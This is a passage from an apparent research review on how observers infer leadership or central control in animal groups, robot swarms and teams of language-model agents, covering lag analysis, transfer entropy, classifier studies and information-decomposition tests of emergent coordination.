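|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
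| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 30 |

The analyst picks a delay τ and compares A's heading at each time *t* with B's heading at *t* + τ. The match is the average cosine of the difference between the two headings:

*C*(τ) = average over *t* of cos[heading of A at *t* − heading of B at *t* + τ].

The match equals 1 when the headings always agree and falls as they diverge. Here it is 0.81 with no delay, rises to 0.92 at a delay of 0.2 seconds and 1.00 at 0.4 seconds, then falls back to 0.92 at 0.6 seconds. Comparing B with A's later headings, at a delay of −0.2 seconds, gives a match of only 0.70. The match is highest at 0.4 seconds, so the analyst draws an arrow from A to B to show that B follows A.

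Repeating this for every pair gives a network of arrows. If B leads a third bird, C, by 0.2 seconds and A leads C by 0.6 seconds, the birds form a hierarchy with A at the top. If C led A instead, the arrows would form a loop with no bird at the top.

Nagy, Ákos and colleagues (2010), in *Hierarchical group dynamics in pigeon flocks*, applied this method to 13 homing pigeons, which flew in flocks of up to ten. Each bird carried a 16-gram GPS logger that recorded its position every 0.2 seconds. The flocks made 11 free flights around their loft and four flights home from about 15 kilometres away.

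About 63 per cent of pairs had a clear leader and follower, with an average delay of 0.37 seconds. Only three of the 15 flights produced a network with any loops, far fewer than if the arrows had been drawn at random. Birds that ranked high in free flights also tended to rank high on flights home (correlation 0.80). The study did not establish whether the leaders were better navigators. When the birds flew home alone, higher-ranked birds took somewhat more direct routes, but the relationship was not statistically significant, even after the researchers left out one bird that had taken a very long detour.

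This hierarchy is not central control as defined here. A high-ranking pigeon has more influence on the flock's direction, but the data contain no evidence that it chooses what each of the others does. Nagy and colleagues add that the roles fluctuate during a flight and the hierarchy appears only on average. Researchers still use the method, as in *Bounded entropy production constrains hierarchical decision-making in homing pigeon flocks* (2026), which ranks the birds in flocks of two, four and eight by their delays.

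### Apparent leaders

Lag analysis assumes that a bird whose turns come later is copying the earlier one. Perna, Grégoire and Mann (2014), in *On the duality between interaction responses and mutual positions*, showed that this assumption can be wrong. They simulated pairs of animals that ignored each other, with each keeping its own position relative to a shared path, apart from small random errors. Neither animal appeared to lead when they moved side by side, but when one was behind the other, lag analysis identified the front animal as the leader because it reached each bend first.

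In Nagy's flocks, too, birds near the front tended to rank high (correlation 0.86). Perna and colleagues accept that if the path is not given in advance, the animal in front is the first to trace it and can reasonably be credited with choosing the route. But an observer must first know that nothing else set the path. *Habitat and social factors shape individual decisions and emergent group structure* describes baboons whose path was partly set by their habitat. They moved faster and in longer columns on roads and where there were many paths.

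Lag analysis can also find a hierarchy without loops when no bird is following another. If three birds respond to the same landmark and never to each other, one after 0.1 seconds, one after 0.5 and one after 0.7, the analysis will find a perfect hierarchy. The same hierarchy will appear on the next flight if each bird's reaction time is stable. A consistent ranking is therefore good evidence that the birds differ in some lasting way, but weaker evidence that the slow ones follow the quick ones.

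Rankings also depend on the length of the time window over which the analyst averages the data. Sridhar, Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring social influence in animal groups across multiple timescales*, analysed groups of 10 and 30 golden shiners, a schooling fish, and of 10 and 30 pigeons. Influence seemed fairly evenly spread over windows of 7 or 15 seconds, but a few individuals seemed to have a disproportionate share when the windows were 30 or 60 seconds long. An analyst could therefore use the same movements to describe the group as egalitarian or as led by a few.

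One reason is that the leader can change. *Identifying influential neighbors in animal flocking*, a study of fish making U-turns, found that Nagy's method gave substantially different delays for the same pair of fish in different parts of one experiment. *Detecting intermittent switching leadership in coupled dynamical systems* (Mwaffo, Keshavan and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem by measuring each individual's influence in successive intervals and looking for when it changes.

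### Whom baboons follow

Baboon troops, unlike starling flocks, have an obvious candidate for leader, because the animals have a clear dominance order. Strandburg-Peshkin, Farine and colleagues (2015), in *Shared decision-making drives collective movement in wild baboons*, tested whether the others follow the dominant animals. *Both Nearest Neighbours and Long-term Affiliates Predict Individual Locations During Collective Movement* uses positions recorded every second for 14 days by collars on 25 members of a troop of 46. These appear to be the same tracking data as in the 2015 study.

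When one baboon moved away from another, the researchers counted a "pull" if the second followed and an "anchor" if the first gave up and returned. This comes closer to measuring influence than a lag does, because it also counts the times an animal set off and was not followed. A lag can make an animal look like a leader when it was only the first to react to a shared cue.

Whether baboons followed depended on how many animals set off and whether those animals agreed on a direction. Dominant baboons were no more likely to be followed than others. When two directions differed by more than 90 degrees, according to the University of Oxford, the followers chose the one with more support. At smaller angles they tended to compromise. *Compromise or choose* reports the same pattern in two groups of vulturine guineafowl, a large African ground bird, though these birds followed males more often than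 females.

The result rules out the leader that most observers would have guessed, but only in one troop over two weeks. Some baboons may still have special influence in particular situations, which Margaret Crofoot, one of the researchers, named as the next question in the press release *The majority rules when baboons vote with their feet* (2015). The result also does not hold for every species. In *Disentangling influence over group speed and direction reveals multiple patterns of influence*, a study of five meerkat groups, dominant females had more influence than others over both speed and direction.

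*Baboon travel progressions as a "social spandrel" in collective animal behaviour* (Fele, Fürtbauer and colleagues, 2025) reports on 13 adults tracked in a group of chacma baboons in South Africa. Earlier work had found that the others were more likely to follow high-ranking animals, so the researchers expected dominant baboons at the head of the column. In 78 marches over 36 days, the dominant baboons were near the middle. The order was consistent, but the best explanation was that each baboon walked near the companions it kept at other times of day. An outsider might mistake this by-product of friendships for a deliberate formation.

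### Granger causality and transfer entropy

Lag analysis finds the delay at which two series match best, but it does not ask whether one animal's past adds anything to what the other's own past already predicts. If B flies in regular circles, its own record may predict its next turn perfectly well without A. *Granger causality*, named after the economist Clive Granger, is a test of this kind. The analyst first predicts B's next value from B's own past, and then from the past of both:

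*B*ₜ = *a* + Σ *b*ₖ *B*ₜ₋ₖ + *e*ₜ

*B*ₜ = *a′* + Σ *b′*ₖ *B*ₜ₋ₖ + Σ *c*ₖ *A*ₜ₋ₖ + *u*ₜ

Here *e* and *u* are the prediction errors, and the sums run over a chosen number of past steps *k*. The strength of the influence from A to B is

*G*(A→B) = ln[variance of *e* / variance of *u*].

If A's past does not help, the two variances are equal and *G* is zero. If it cuts the variance from 4 to 1, *G* is ln 4, or about 1.39. In this form the test detects only influences that a linear equation can capture.

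Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced a measure without that restriction. *Transfer entropy* is the average amount of information that A's past gives about B's next step, beyond what B's past already gives. If *b* with a prime is B's next state, and **b** and **a** are the recent states of B and A, then

*T*(A→B) = Σ *p*(*b′*, **b**, **a**) log₂[*p*(*b′* | **b**, **a**) / *p*(*b′* | **b**)],

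where the sum runs over all combinations of states. For example, take again the pair in which A tosses a fair coin and B copies it with probability 0.82, but let B act one round later. B's own past leaves its next choice at 50 per cent, while A's last choice raises the probability of the right guess to 82 per cent. The transfer entropy is 0.82 log₂(0.82/0.5) + 0.18 log₂(0.18/0.5), or about 0.32 bits per round. From B to A it is zero, because B's past says nothing about A's next toss.

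This asymmetry allows a check. *Criticality and Chaos in Auditory and Vestibular Sensing* (2023) notes that when an experimenter supplies a stimulus, the transfer entropy from the response back to the stimulus should be zero. A nonzero value means there is an error in the data or the calculation.

### How the measures fail

Both measures detect whether A's past helps to predict B. It can do so even when A does not affect B, most clearly when the two share a common cause. Suppose that the hidden centre from the earlier broadcast example sends its coin toss to both agents, but B acts on it one round later than A. B's choice then matches A's previous choice 82 per cent of the time. The transfer entropy is again 0.32 bits from A to B and zero from B to A, as if B were copying A, although the two have no contact. Granger causality and lag analysis would also suggest that A influences B.

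Untracked animals cause a similar error. Suppose an untracked animal, M, copies A, and B copies M, each with a delay of one round and a probability of 0.82. The analyst finds a transfer entropy of about 0.12 bits from A to B at a delay of two rounds and may conclude that A influences B directly. If M instead led both A and B, the analyst might credit A with M's influence on B. In the baboon studies, many of the animals had no tracking collar.

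Coarse sampling can hide a real influence. In the copying example, an observer who records only every second round always misses the choice that B is about to copy. Because A's tosses are independent, the recorded ones give no information about B's next recorded choice, and the transfer entropy falls to zero. If A changes its behaviour only occasionally, A's change and B's copy of it will often fall between the same two observations. The two then seem to act together, as they would on an order from a centre, which can be a worse error than missing the link. Recording every 0.2 seconds, as in the pigeon study, would make many neighbouring starlings appear to turn at once.

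The usual reply to the first two problems is to take third parties into account. The analyst asks whether A's past still helps to predict B once the past of some third series, Z, is known:

*T*(A→B | Z) = Σ *p*(*b′*, **b**, **a**, **z**) log₂[*p*(*b′* | **b**, **a**, **z**) / *p*(*b′* | **b**, **z**)].

If Z is the centre's signal in the first example, or M's choices in the second, the result is zero and the false arrow disappears. *Information Flows?* (2015) describes this as the main advantage of the conditional measure. But the measure works only if someone has recorded Z, and it needs much more data. Even if ten agents have only two choices each, their last choices can combine in 1,024 ways, and the analyst has to see each combination often enough to estimate what follows it.

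*Information Flows?* also objects that even a correct value for transfer entropy may not describe something passing from A to B. Suppose that A tosses a fair coin for each choice, and B chooses 1 if its own last choice differed from A's, and 0 otherwise. The transfer entropy from A to B is then one bit. But neither A's last choice nor B's helps predict B's next choice on its own. Only the two together determine it, so it is misleading to say that the whole bit came from A.

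Removing a member is a more direct test because it is an intervention. In Perna's study, removing the front animal from one of the simulated pairs leaves the other's path exactly the same, which shows that it was never following. A real follower would lose its guide. In a larger group, if removal changes nothing, that is only weak evidence that the missing member had no influence, because the others may each respond to several animals. Hayes reports that a starling probably responds to six or seven neighbours. In *Resilience and controllability of dynamic collective behaviors*, Komareji and Bouffanais (2013) argue that losing a few members of a simulated swarm with links of this kind does not cut the rest off from one another. For such groups, making one member turn, the test that could expose a shill, is more informative.

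### From animals to artificial agents

Lag analysis and transfer entropy need only a time-stamped record of what each member did, so an observer can apply them to software agents' posts or code changes as easily as to pigeons' headings. With software agents, too, these methods can identify false leaders. If one agent checks a public web page every minute and another every ten minutes, the first will usually react to news before the second and appear to lead it, even if neither has any information about the other. Delays from a queue or a slower computer could have the same effect.

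The speed at which a change spreads is harder to use with software agents. It is informative in starlings because biologists know roughly how fast the birds react, can see how far apart they are, and know they have no hidden channel that reaches the whole flock at once. Software agents may have private channels that reach every member in a fraction of a second. The distance between two agents is the number of steps a message must take from one to the other, which an outsider may not know.

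Researchers also cannot return a baboon troop to the same morning and watch it again without one of its members. An operator who has saved the state of a fleet can do something close to this by running it many times from that state, with and without a particular agent, to see how much the others' behaviour changes. An outside observer usually has to wait for an agent to fail or for someone to shut it down, and then consider whether the cause of the failure also affected the rest.

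## Tests on simulated and robotic swarms, with human judges and with classifiers

Researchers who simulate a swarm, or build one from robots, write its rules, so they can check an inference about who leads it, which biologists tracking a flock can seldom do. They have used such swarms to test how well people and classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) can judge a group from its motion. In most of these tests, the people or classifiers judged what a group was doing or whether it was organised, and in hardly any did they judge who controlled it.

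### The habit of assuming a leader

An observer who expects groups to have leaders starts with prior odds that favour central control. In *Turtles, termites, and traffic jams*, the education researcher Mitchel Resnick calls this expectation the "centralized mindset". He writes that most people assume the front bird in a flock leads and the others follow.

Resnick's evidence is informal. He watched high-school students and others use StarLogo, a programming environment he developed in which users write rules for thousands of simulated creatures, and analysed how they reasoned. Such observations can show that some people think this way, but not how many do or how often it misleads them. To measure that, researchers would have to show people both led and leaderless groups, because someone who always answers "there is a leader" would get every led group right without any skill. Flock-watchers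 have also disagreed about leaders. Selous dismissed the idea, and Heppner later proposed one.

St-Onge, Levillain and colleagues (2019), in *Collective expression*, came closer to measuring whether people see leaders. They showed 27 people with dance experience eight sequences in which six small robots moved between points on a table. After each sequence, the viewers rated from 0 to 6 how far they agreed with several statements, including that the robots tended to follow one of the group. In every sequence, each robot followed the same decentralised rule, keeping a certain distance from the others and heading for a goal the researchers had scripted. In some sequences the researchers delayed some robots' response to the goal, so that one robot could set off seconds before the rest.

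Ratings for following rose with ratings for how coherent the group seemed (rank correlation 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement) and, more weakly, with ratings for how expressive it seemed (0.20). These ratings record impressions, and it is not obvious what a correct rating would have been. The robot that set off first gave no orders. The others were heading for the same goal after a delay, although their attraction to one another may also have drawn them after the first robot. A viewer who took that robot for a leader would have made the same error that lag analysis produces when animals react to a shared landmark at different speeds.

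### What human judges can recognise

Harvey, Merrick and Abbass (2018), in *Assessing Human Judgment of Computationally Generated Swarming Behavior*, tested whether people agree on what swarming looks like. Thirty people aged 21 to 82 watched 144 simulations of moving dots. The simulations used a simplified version of Reynolds's flocking model, with some, all or none of its three rules (attraction, alignment and separation). For each simulation, participants said whether the motion looked like lifelike swarming, whether the dots formed a group, and whether they were generally moving in the same direction.

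The same researchers had earlier used mathematical measures to decide which combinations of rules produce swarming. By that standard, 90 of the 144 simulations were swarms, and most participants agreed about each of the 90. Across all 144 simulations, the share who answered "swarming" ranged from about 5 per cent to about 90 per cent, so participants were never unanimous. Some people recognised every slow swarm, while others were more easily persuaded when the dots moved faster. Harvey and colleagues concluded that swarming is a matter of degree and that each person has a different threshold for it.

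The number of members an observer sees can affect the answer. When the rules made dots attract and align with each other but not keep apart, the dots merged into one, two or three overlapping clumps. Usually no more than half the participants called these dots grouped, apparently because they saw each clump as a single dot.

People took longer to decide whether the dots were moving in the same direction than whether they were swarming, and many leaned forward to look more closely. Harvey and colleagues suggest that people judge swarming from an overall impression and direction from individual dots. St-Onge and colleagues cite similar behaviour among people watching robot swarms, some of whom deliberately unfocused their eyes and waited for a pattern to appear. Relying on an overall impression may work well for recognising a swarm but badly for judging who controls it, because the evidence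 about control is in which member reacts to which, and when.

Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016), in *Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, asked people to recognise three behaviours against background noise: rendezvous (gathering), flocking (travelling together) and dispersion (spreading out). Participants were good at recognising all three, and best at rendezvous. How long they watched also affected how well they recognised flocking. An operator needs this skill to supervise a swarm, but each of the three behaviours could come from a central plan or from local rules.

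*A Turing Test for Collective Motion* (Herbert-Read, Romenskyy and Sumpter, 2015) reports a third experiment, in which members of the public playing an online game could tell real schools of fish from a model whose statistical properties were consistent with theirs. According to Uppsala University's *An online game reveals something fishy about mathematical models* (2015), the game had six questions, and players who answered all six correctly often mentioned how the fish were arranged and how smoothly they moved. If each question offered two choices, a guesser would get all six right about once in 64 games, so some of those players may have been lucky.

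The model matched the fish on the statistics that the researchers had compared, but differed from them in other ways that a viewer could see. If the two had been strictly observationally equivalent, no viewer could have told them apart. The result gives some reason to hope that people could notice signs of central control that a standard set of measurements misses. But the players were looking for flaws in a simulation of a leaderless school, and those flaws were not signs of central control.

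None of these studies asked people to tell a centrally controlled group from a self-organised one. Harvey's dots never had a leader, so even perfect scores would not have shown that anyone could recognise central control.

Vega and Nowzari report mixed answers when they ask people whether a drone light show is a swarm. Engineers tend to say yes because the drones coordinate successfully, while biologists and psychologists say no because of how the coordination comes about. This is a remark and not a survey, but it suggests that a direct test should ask judges a clearer, more specific question, such as whether one computer chose all the paths.

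The groups would also have to match in everything except their control. If all the centrally controlled examples were drone shows and all the self-organised ones were starlings, people could score perfectly just by recognising birds. University of Colorado Boulder's *Can leaderless societies get stuff done* (2026) describes matched groups of simulated bee colonies. In some colonies a coordinator decided which bee did what, and in others each bee acted on its own tolerance for risk. The researchers found no difference in outcome, whatever the number of bees and the conditions around them, so a judge who saw only how well each colony did would have had to guess.

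The bees' minute-by-minute behaviour might still have differed. In the model, the leaderless colony also appeared more resilient in some ways, because a group that depends on one decision-maker is vulnerable if that individual dies or loses contact. Removing members might therefore reveal a coordinator, if no deputy takes over.

### Detecting organisation from paths

Classifiers can use details that people overlook, such as small differences in timing among hundreds of members. da Silva and Maia (2023), in *Detecting Evidence of Organization in Groups by Trajectories*, tried to detect whether a group is organised from its members' positions alone. They adapted four simulations from NetLogo, a platform for modelling groups of agents, and made an organised and a disorganised version of each:

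| Simulation | Agents | Organised version | Disorganised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ants | 150 | Ants lay scent trails that lead others to food | Each ant searches alone |
| Wolves and sheep | 15 wolves | An alpha wolf chooses the prey for all | Each wolf hunts alone |
| Birds | 300 | Birds flock by local rules | Birds wander at random |
| Two ant colonies | 20 | Ants lay scent trails that lead others to food | Each ant searches alone |

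Their better method works in three steps. It first compares every pair of agents over a window of 25 or 50 time steps and calculates how different they are:

*D* = (1 − |*s*|) × *d*,

where *s* is the similarity of their paths and *d* is the distance between them on a scale from 0 to 1. A clustering program then puts agents into the same cluster if enough of them lie within a difference of 0.01 of each other. Finally, the method scores how distinct the clusters are. For each agent,

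score = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is its average distance from the rest of its own cluster and *b* is its average distance from the nearest other cluster. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 4, the score is 0.75. A score near 1 means that the clusters are clearly separate, and a score near or below 0 means that they are not.

With windows of 50 steps, the organised groups generally scored higher than the disorganised ones, whose scores stayed near or below zero. The birds scored lowest of the organised groups. Da Silva and Maia attribute this to the birds' world having no edges, so that a bird leaving on one side reappears on the other.

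The scores do not separate led groups from leaderless ones. The wolves, whose alpha chose their prey, reached 0.6, and the two ant colonies, which had no leader, exceeded 0.6 at times. The method detects that some agents move together and apart from others, whatever the reason. It would probably also find organisation among floating objects if a current carried them downriver in separate clumps.

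The formula can also wrongly count distant agents as neighbours if their paths are very similar. The researchers included distance so that agents which move alike but are too far apart to interact would not count as a group. Two agents with a path similarity of 0.9 and a distance of 0.1 differ by 0.01, so they count as neighbours. Two agents as far apart as possible also differ by 0.01 if their path similarity is 0.99, so they count as neighbours too.

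The study also gives no accuracy rate. da Silva and Maia compared smoothed curves for the two versions of each simulation and did not set a score above which a group counts as organised. In small groups the clustering program sometimes found no clusters, which left the score undefined. These problems would matter to an observer who has one unfamiliar group and no disorganised version to compare it with.

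The second method links similar agents into a network and measures the network's entropy, which is low if each agent has links to only a few others. Entropy separated the organised and disorganised versions clearly for the wolves and the single ant colony, but less clearly for the birds and the two colonies.

Both methods were meant to improve on one that Wolfgang Trumler and Mike Gerdes proposed in 2008, which divides the range of each coordinate into bins, counts the agents in each bin and calculates the entropy of the distribution. The entropy is 3 bits if agents are spread evenly over eight bins and falls to 1 bit if they gather evenly in two. Trumler and Gerdes tested the method on simulated bees spreading pollen and on simulated chickens, which crowd round an injured bird and peck it. Da Silva and Maia object that Trumler and Gerdes did not try larger groups or environments. When da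 Silva and Maia applied the method to their own simulations, it separated the two versions fairly well for the birds and wolves but poorly for the ants.

da Silva and Maia also describe two earlier classifiers that came closer to identifying a control architecture. One sorted groups into eight kinds of organisation, including hierarchies, teams and coalitions, from the messages that the agents exchanged. The other sorted them into four kinds from images of the simulation. Both gave satisfactory results, but da Silva and Maia call the set-ups unrealistic. The first assumed that rival groups share their messages, and the second identified the organisation from nothing but pictures of the scene.

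The image classifier had roughly the same information as an outside observer, so its success is some evidence that a hierarchy can look different from a team. However, it may have learned to recognise only one particular program for a hierarchy, and no image could reveal a central controller that imitated a team perfectly.

### Recognising a formation from a few members

An observer often cannot track a whole group, so Brown and Goodrich (2014), in *Limited Bandwidth Recognition of Collective Behaviors in Bio-Inspired Swarms*, studied how much an observer can learn about the rest from a few members. They simulated 100 robots that avoid very close neighbours, align with those at medium range and move towards those further away. The robots start at random and, with the same settings, sometimes form a flock that travels in one direction and sometimes a ring that circles on the spot. Brown and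 Goodrich chose settings that made the two about equally likely, so that a classifier could not do well by always giving the more common answer.

Their classifier used two facts about each sampled robot: how fast it was turning and how many neighbours it detected. It applied Bayes' rule and chose the formation *b* that maximises

*P*(*b*) × Π *P*(*n*ᵢ | *b*) *P*(*w*ᵢ | *b*),

where *n*ᵢ is the number of neighbours of robot *i*, *w*ᵢ is its turning rate, and the product runs over all the sampled robots. The neighbour counts alone are informative. In simulations of 200 robots, the average was about 19 in a ring, with a standard deviation of 4, and 47 in a flock, with a standard deviation of 12. If the counts follow a bell curve, a robot with 22 neighbours favours a ring by about 20 to 1.

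A second robot with 22 neighbours would raise the odds to about 400 to 1 if its count were independent of the first. The classifier assumes this independence, but robots close together share many of their neighbours, so it can be overconfident. Brown and Goodrich accept that the assumption may be false, but they take the success of such a simple classifier as evidence that readings from individual robots are a good guide to the whole group's formation.

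After the robots had moved for 90 seconds, the classifier was highly accurate even when it sampled a single robot. After five seconds it did extremely poorly. Many swarms that later formed a ring first stretched out like a flock, and many that later formed a flock were at first so stretched out that each robot had few neighbours, as in a ring. An observer can therefore be wrong because the group has not settled yet, and sampling more members at that moment may not help.

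For larger swarms, Brown and Goodrich checked only whether the ring and flock formations still differ, and found that they do. With 400 robots, the average number of neighbours was 34 in a ring and 76 in a flock. Brown and Goodrich expected the classifier to work at these sizes but left the test to future work.

They also tried a second flocking model, by the biologist Iain Couzin and colleagues, in which the formations look more alike. The classifier needed more than ten robots, and enough readings from each, to reach high accuracy. Most of its errors were flocks it mistook for rings. It did noticeably worse when a disordered swarm was added as a third possibility. That test left out five of 300 simulations because they never settled into a clear formation, but an observer in the field could not leave such groups out.

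The method suits operators who are monitoring their own swarm over a weak radio link, since the robots report how many neighbours they detect. It cannot reveal who is in control, because the same leaderless rules produce both the flock and the ring. Sampling also makes a hidden leader easy to miss. If one robot in 100 is steering the rest, a random sample of five has a 5 per cent chance of including it.

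### Classifying the tactics of an attacking swarm

Military researchers have tried to identify the rule behind a swarm's movements as well as its formation. In *Swarm Characteristics Classification Using Neural Networks*, Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues (2024) simulated ten attackers chasing ten unarmed defenders across a flat area. The attackers either share out the targets, one each, or all go for the nearest one. They also steer either towards a target's present position or towards the point where they expect to intercept it, which gives four possible tactics.

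The researchers simulated 4,800 engagements, 1,200 for each tactic, and trained neural networks to identify the tactic from the attackers' positions and velocities. Nearly all the network designs were correct in 90 to 97 per cent of engagements not used in training. Guessing would give 25 per cent, and logistic regression, a simple statistical method, gave 32 per cent. Most of the information was in the velocities, and removing the positions did not make the networks less accurate.

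Extending the observation window from the first 20 time steps, about 15 per cent of an average engagement, to 58 steps improved accuracy by less than four percentage points. A longer window might even have made the task harder. Attackers that share out targets begin to double up as they eliminate defenders, so they behave more like attackers that all go for the nearest defender.

Accuracy stayed about the same or improved when the researchers simulated 25, 50, 75 and 100 agents on each side, but they made separate training and test engagements for each size. The result shows that the method works for larger swarms, but not that a network trained on ten attackers would recognise the tactics of a hundred.

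Noise reduced accuracy more, to about 80 per cent at the highest level, where the typical error in a measured velocity was half the attackers' usual speed. The networks still classified fairly well whether the attackers were sharing out targets, because this strongly affects the attackers' directions. They were less accurate at identifying the method of steering, which has a smaller effect on direction.

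Peltier and colleagues label attackers that share out targets as "communicating", the closest of their categories to a control architecture. But the label does not specify how the attackers share out the targets. The researchers note that the attackers need either perfect communication or complete knowledge of the scene, in which case each can calculate the whole allocation for itself. A central dispatcher whose orders arrived without delay could produce the same paths, and no network trained on paths could then tell the three arrangements apart.

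The percentages also depend on how common each tactic is, and the researchers made all four equally common. Suppose one tactic occurs in only 1 per cent of real engagements, and a network is right 97 per cent of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other three tactics. It would correctly report the rare tactic in 0.97 per cent of all engagements and wrongly report it in 0.99 per cent, so about half of its reports of that tactic would be false.

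### Whether results carry over to new groups

A classifier is useful to an outside observer only if it works on groups unlike those in its training data. Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues (2025), in *Swarm Characteristic Classification using Robust Neural Networks with Optimized Controllable Inputs*, tested this in their own simulator by varying the number of defenders, how they moved and the amount of noise. They also explain that the earlier result on noise came from 51 networks, each trained for one level of noise. The 80 per cent figure therefore applies to a network tested at the noise level it was trained on.

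Networks trained under only one condition did not always become less accurate when conditions changed. Those trained with few defenders became more accurate when tested with more. But a network trained on one kind of defender movement struggled to recognise the attackers' tactics when the defenders moved very differently, though it did well with the same or similar movements. Training on very noisy data helped with noisy tests but tended to increase errors on clean ones.

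Training on a mixture of conditions helped in all three cases. A network trained on five kinds of defender movement was more than 90 per cent accurate on four of them. The exception was defenders flying straight at the attackers, who then had little need to manoeuvre and so revealed little about their tactics. A network trained with 1 to 15 defenders was 75 to 94 per cent accurate with only two to five. But the training mixture included every condition tested, so these results do not show how accurate a network would be in a condition missing from its training.

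The study then used the defenders' movements as an intervention. A program searched for movements that would make the attackers respond differently under each tactic, while keeping the defenders inside a permitted area. It scored each set of movements by simulating the same engagement under all four tactics and adding up the probabilities, in per cent, that the network assigned to the correct tactic. The best set scored 399 out of a possible 400.

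This supports the argument that an observer can learn more by disturbing a group than by watching it. But 399 measures the network's confidence in one simulated engagement, not its accuracy across many. The program could find good movements only because it had the rules for all four tactics and could calculate how each would respond. An observer who does not know what architectures a group might have cannot plan a disturbance so precisely.

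Peltier's networks also have no "none of these" option. The percentages they assign to the four tactics always add up to 100, so a swarm using a fifth tactic still gets one of the four labels. A classifier trained to choose between central control and self-organisation would have the same problem with a swarm following a script loaded in advance, or with one that mixes central and local decisions.

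None of these studies trained a classifier on one simulator and tested it on another. When Brown and Goodrich moved to Couzin's model, they recalculated the typical neighbour counts and turning rates from simulations of that model. The old neighbour counts could well have misled the classifier, because rings in the first model have a large empty centre, while those in Couzin's are tightly packed. The experiment with fish schools suggests a similar risk. If a simulation differs visibly from real fish even when their statistics agree, a classifier may learn details that exist only in the simulation.

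Tests on real swarms are scarce. Peltier and colleagues looked for public data in 2024 and found nothing suitable. They obtained records from a contest between student drone swarms, but it had only about ten engagements, complicated by vehicle failures and communication problems. Their simulations assume that an observer can track every attacker continuously without confusing one with another, and that all the attackers use the same tactic throughout. *Swarm intention identification via dynamic distribution probability image* (2024) reports flight experiments as well as simulations, and its classifier performed well despite noise. But that classifier identifies what a swarm intends to do, which could be the same whether one computer or the drones themselves made the decisions.

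Designers can also make a swarm's leader harder to identify, so a classifier that works on ordinary swarms may fail on swarms designed to conceal their leader.

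## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

Researchers who build a team of language-model agents know its architecture, and they can rerun the team with and without a particular instruction or communication channel. Most have used such experiments to study how well teams work, or whether a team is more than a collection of individuals. Few have asked whether an outsider could tell who is in control.

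### A guessing game for ten agents

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used a game in which agents must complement each other without communicating. Ten agents each name a number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see each other's guesses or know how many others are playing. Suppose the target is 73. If all ten agents reason alike, they all say 7 for a total of 70, then all say 8 for a total of 80, and keep alternating. The group can win if seven agents say 7 and three say 8.

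Identical agents behave differently only by chance. A model's temperature setting controls how random its answers are. In preliminary runs, raising it from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50 per cent. Each additional agent in the group lowered the odds by about 8 per cent.

In the main experiment, Riedl ran 600 groups of agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 200 under each of three sets of instructions. The plain instructions explained the game and recommended halving the remaining range at each step. The second set also gave each agent a persona with an occupation and a personality. The third kept the personas and told agents to think about what the others might guess and to complement them. No group had a controller, but its members' behaviour had a common cause because they all received the same feedback after every round.

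Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions, so an observer could not have told the conditions apart just by seeing which groups won. Riedl therefore examined how well the agents' guesses, separately and together, predict what the group does next.

### Information that only the group carries

Information decomposition splits what two sources, A and B, reveal about a target, Y. Redundant information (*R*) is available from either source, unique information (*U*) from only one of them, and synergistic information (*S*) only from both together. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain how the parts add up, where *I* is mutual information in bits:

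*I*(A; Y) = *R* + *U*(A)

*I*(B; Y) = *R* + *U*(B)

*I*(A and B; Y) = *R* + *U*(A) + *U*(B) + *S*

The simplest case of pure synergy is the exclusive-or of two bits, the same rule that made transfer entropy misleading in the earlier coin-tossing example. A and B each toss a fair coin, and Y is 1 if the results differ and 0 if they match. Neither result alone helps to predict Y, but the two together determine it. The first two quantities are therefore 0 and the third is 1, so the whole bit is synergistic. Two other arrangements give the same total but divide it differently:

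| How Y arises | From A alone | From B alone | From both | Type of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y shows whether A and B differ | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | Synergistic |
| A, B and Y are always the same | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundant |
| Y equals A, and B is unrelated | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | Unique to A |

Synergy can arise without coordination. In the exclusive-or example, A and B toss their coins independently, and the synergy comes entirely from the way Y combines the results. It can also arise under central control. Suppose a centre picks Y at random, tosses a coin for A's choice, and orders B to make whichever choice produces that Y. Each agent's orders look random on their own, and the synergy is again one bit.

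The three equations have four unknowns, so analysts need another rule to set one of the unknowns. A common rule sets *R* to the smaller of *I*(A; Y) and *I*(B; Y). Riedl and Rosas accept that researchers have proposed many other rules, some with incompatible aims, and that none is best for every purpose.

The choice of redundancy rule matters when the target is the agents' own future. Suppose two agents that never interact each pick 0 or 1 at random and then stick to it. Over many such pairs, the present choices carry two bits of information about the next ones, one from each agent. The smaller-of-the-two rule counts one of these bits as redundant and the other as synergistic. The rule in Riedl's main analysis gives the same result in this case. A raw synergy score can therefore come entirely from agents repeating their own choices, so it needs to be compared with scores from groups that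 do not coordinate.

### What the guesses showed

One of Riedl's tests takes every pair of agents and measures how much synergistic information their current guesses carry about their next ones. The other uses the group's error, V, which is the total of the guesses minus the target:

score = *I*(V now; V next) − Σ *I*(guess of agent *k* now; V next),

where the sum runs over all the agents. A positive score means that the group's error predicts its own next value better than the separate guesses do when their contributions are added up. The score penalises redundancy heavily. If ten identical agents each carried the same full bit about the next error, the score would be 1 − 10, or −9.

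Riedl compared the real records with scrambled ones. One method swaps guesses among the agents within a round, which keeps the total but destroys any lasting roles. Another cuts the record into short blocks of rounds and rearranges them, which destroys longer-term patterns. The strictest comparison uses simulated agents that always halve the range after feedback, and removes from the data whatever such agents would have done.

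Both tests found synergy when results were pooled over all the groups, but results for single groups were much weaker. On the error test, only 3.5 per cent of groups were significant at the 5 per cent level, which is fewer than chance would produce. The pooled result presumably comes from many groups that each scored slightly above their scrambled versions. On the pair test, 32 per cent of groups were significant. The share was 37 per cent with plain instructions, 44 per cent with personas and 18 per cent among groups told to think about the others.

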